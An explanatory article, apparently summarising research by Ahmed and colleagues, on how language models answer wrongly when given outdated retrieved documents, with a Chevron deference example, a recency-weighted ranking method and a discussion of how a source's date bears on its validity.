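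GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly on its own, but changed 74 of those answers (89%) when given old documents. The paper doesn't state which prompt produced this result, but lists it among results for the instruction to follow the document, so the researchers probably used that instruction. The 89% should therefore not be read as the rate at which GPT-5.5 defers to an old page it happens to find. On the other subjects, where the samples were small, it changed 12 of 46 answers on law, 2 of 18 on software and 2 of 15 on platform policy.

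In a separate test, the researchers gave two models the date of each recommendation and the date of the question, and asked whether the recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 86 of the 87 present recommendations as current, but only 10 of the 87 old ones. The labels separated the two groups well, though the model may simply have been less likely to label anything from an earlier year as current. Even so, when instructed to follow the document, Qwen answered wrongly for 36 of 49 old documents that it had labelled uncertain.

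### The same document before and after it lapsed

Old and new documents differ in content as well as age. To isolate the effect of time, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals with a clear date on which the old advice lapsed. They showed each model the same evidence and question twice, once with the current date set before the lapse and once with it set after. The old answer was correct the first time and the new one the second. In two further versions, the prompt also stated when the old advice lapsed, either in a sentence or in a small table.

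The table shows how much the share of old answers fell after the lapse. A perfect score is 100 percentage points.

| Model | Dates only | Lapse stated in a sentence | Lapse stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When the prompt gave only dates, the two large models switched correctly in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. When the prompt also stated the lapse, they switched in 47 to 50.

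Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models have the dates but don't use them reliably. But the dates may not have been enough. A model can't determine from 2019 evidence and a 2025 question whether a rule changed in between, unless it learned that in training. In the explicit version, the models only had to compare two dates, which the large ones did almost perfectly and the small ones often got wrong.

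The researchers also looked at how the large models made this comparison. They used up to 20 questions per model on which the answer changed correctly with the date. For each question, they ran the prompt with a present date before the lapse, saved the hidden state at the words giving that date, and copied it into the run with the later date. This shifted the preference between the two answers as much as rewriting the date itself did. Copying the state at the document's own date had almost no effect.

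This result is less surprising than it sounds, because copying at the model's first layer was close to rewriting the date. The researchers learned more by following the effect through later layers, where attention heads accounted for much of the early processing. The same heads also helped to compare ordinary dates and to decide whether a number exceeded a threshold. The models therefore seem to use a general ability to compare quantities when judging whether advice still applies, and this ability doesn't help without information about when the advice lapsed.

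### Chevron deference, from question to answer

Ahmed and colleagues mention the end of Chevron deference as an example of a legal reversal. Under this rule, named after a 1984 Supreme Court decision, American judges generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court overruled that decision on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot in December 2026 whether federal courts must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A model whose training ended in December 2023 will probably answer yes, while one with a later cutoff will probably answer no. The first answer is the same kind of error as naming Wolf as governor in 2024, because it was correct when the model's training ended.

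Now suppose the chatbot first searches the web and finds a law school's guide from 2019, which explains that courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The guide matches the question almost word for word, so the search tool ranks it highly. A model that would have answered no without the search may now answer yes and cite the guide. If the student follows the link, they will find that the guide passes the first four of the five checks on a source. It fails the last, whether it is still valid, but nothing on the page shows that it is out of date.

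If the software adds a note that the rule ended on 28 June 2024, a capable model only has to check that December 2026 is later. If the student had asked whether courts followed the rule in 2015, the answer would be yes, and the 2019 guide would be a better source than a 2025 article that describes only the present rule.

### Ranking documents by date

Search software could try to keep old documents away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking method that takes the four best matches for a question and scores each one:

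score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing earlier guidance

Similarity measures how closely the document's meaning matches the question. Recency is 0 for the oldest year in the collection and 1 for the newest.

In the Chevron example, suppose the collection runs from 1985 to 2025. The 2019 guide has a recency of 34/40, or 0.85, and a similarity of 0.92, so it scores 0.885. A 2025 article on *Loper Bright* has a recency of 1 but a similarity of only 0.70, because much of it is about the case itself. It scores 0.85 and ranks below the guide. If the software detects that the article describes the end of the old rule, the extra 0.1 raises the article's score to 0.95 and puts it first. But if the law school has moved its guide to a new website and the software records the guide's date as 2025, the guide scores 0.96 and ranks first again.

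In the experiment, each question had one current document and two outdated ones. With accurate dates, the method reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on medicine and law. Poisoning rates remained between 53% and 61%, although these figures appear to include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. Without dates, the change ranged from a 4-point reduction to an increase of about 1 point, and chance could explain all of these results. With incorrect dates, the method never picked the current document.

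In a simpler experiment, where every current document had a correct date, a rule based on recency cut poisoning to zero for both GPT-4o and a Claude model. Ahmed and colleagues don't consider that a realistic estimate.

In these tests the newest document was always right because the researchers built the collection that way. On the open web, a blog post from this year may repeat advice from an old textbook, a recent announcement may describe a rule that hasn't taken effect yet, and a draft may be newer than the guideline in force. Preferring the newest document also fails for questions about the past, and it can lead an agent to ignore an old but authoritative source that nobody has had a reason to replace.

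### What a date on a source shows

A document can't take account of anything that happened after its author finished it. A reader who knows that the law changed in June 2024 can therefore rule out a 2019 guide as a source for the current rule. A 2025 guide may also be out of date, because its author may not have heard of the change. A "last updated" date is even weaker evidence, because it may refer to a new page layout or one corrected typo.

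Without knowledge of a particular change, a reader can only judge how likely one is. If a kind of fact has the same chance r of changing each year, the chance that a statement still holds after n years is

P(unchanged) = (1 − r)ⁿ

If a post has a 20% chance of changing hands each year, a five-year-old page has about a 33% chance of naming the current holder. If a rule has a 2% chance of changing each year, a page of the same age has about a 90% chance of stating the current rule. The opening date of a tram line shouldn't change. So a page's age can be a good reason to doubt what it says, depending on how often that kind of fact changes.

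An age limit on sources would have worked badly for Chevron deference. For most of the rule's life, a reader who rejected every source more than five years old would have discarded accurate accounts of it. In July 2024, the same reader would still have accepted a textbook from that spring, although the Supreme Court had overruled Chevron in June.

Looking for the change is more reliable. The issuing body's website may have the version now in force, a law or guideline may state when it took effect, and a search for the rule's name with "overruled", "withdrawn" or "replaced" may find its successor. This works well for a famous decision such as *Loper Bright*. But a software company may edit its documentation without announcing the change, and the reader will then find it only by comparing the current page with the answer.
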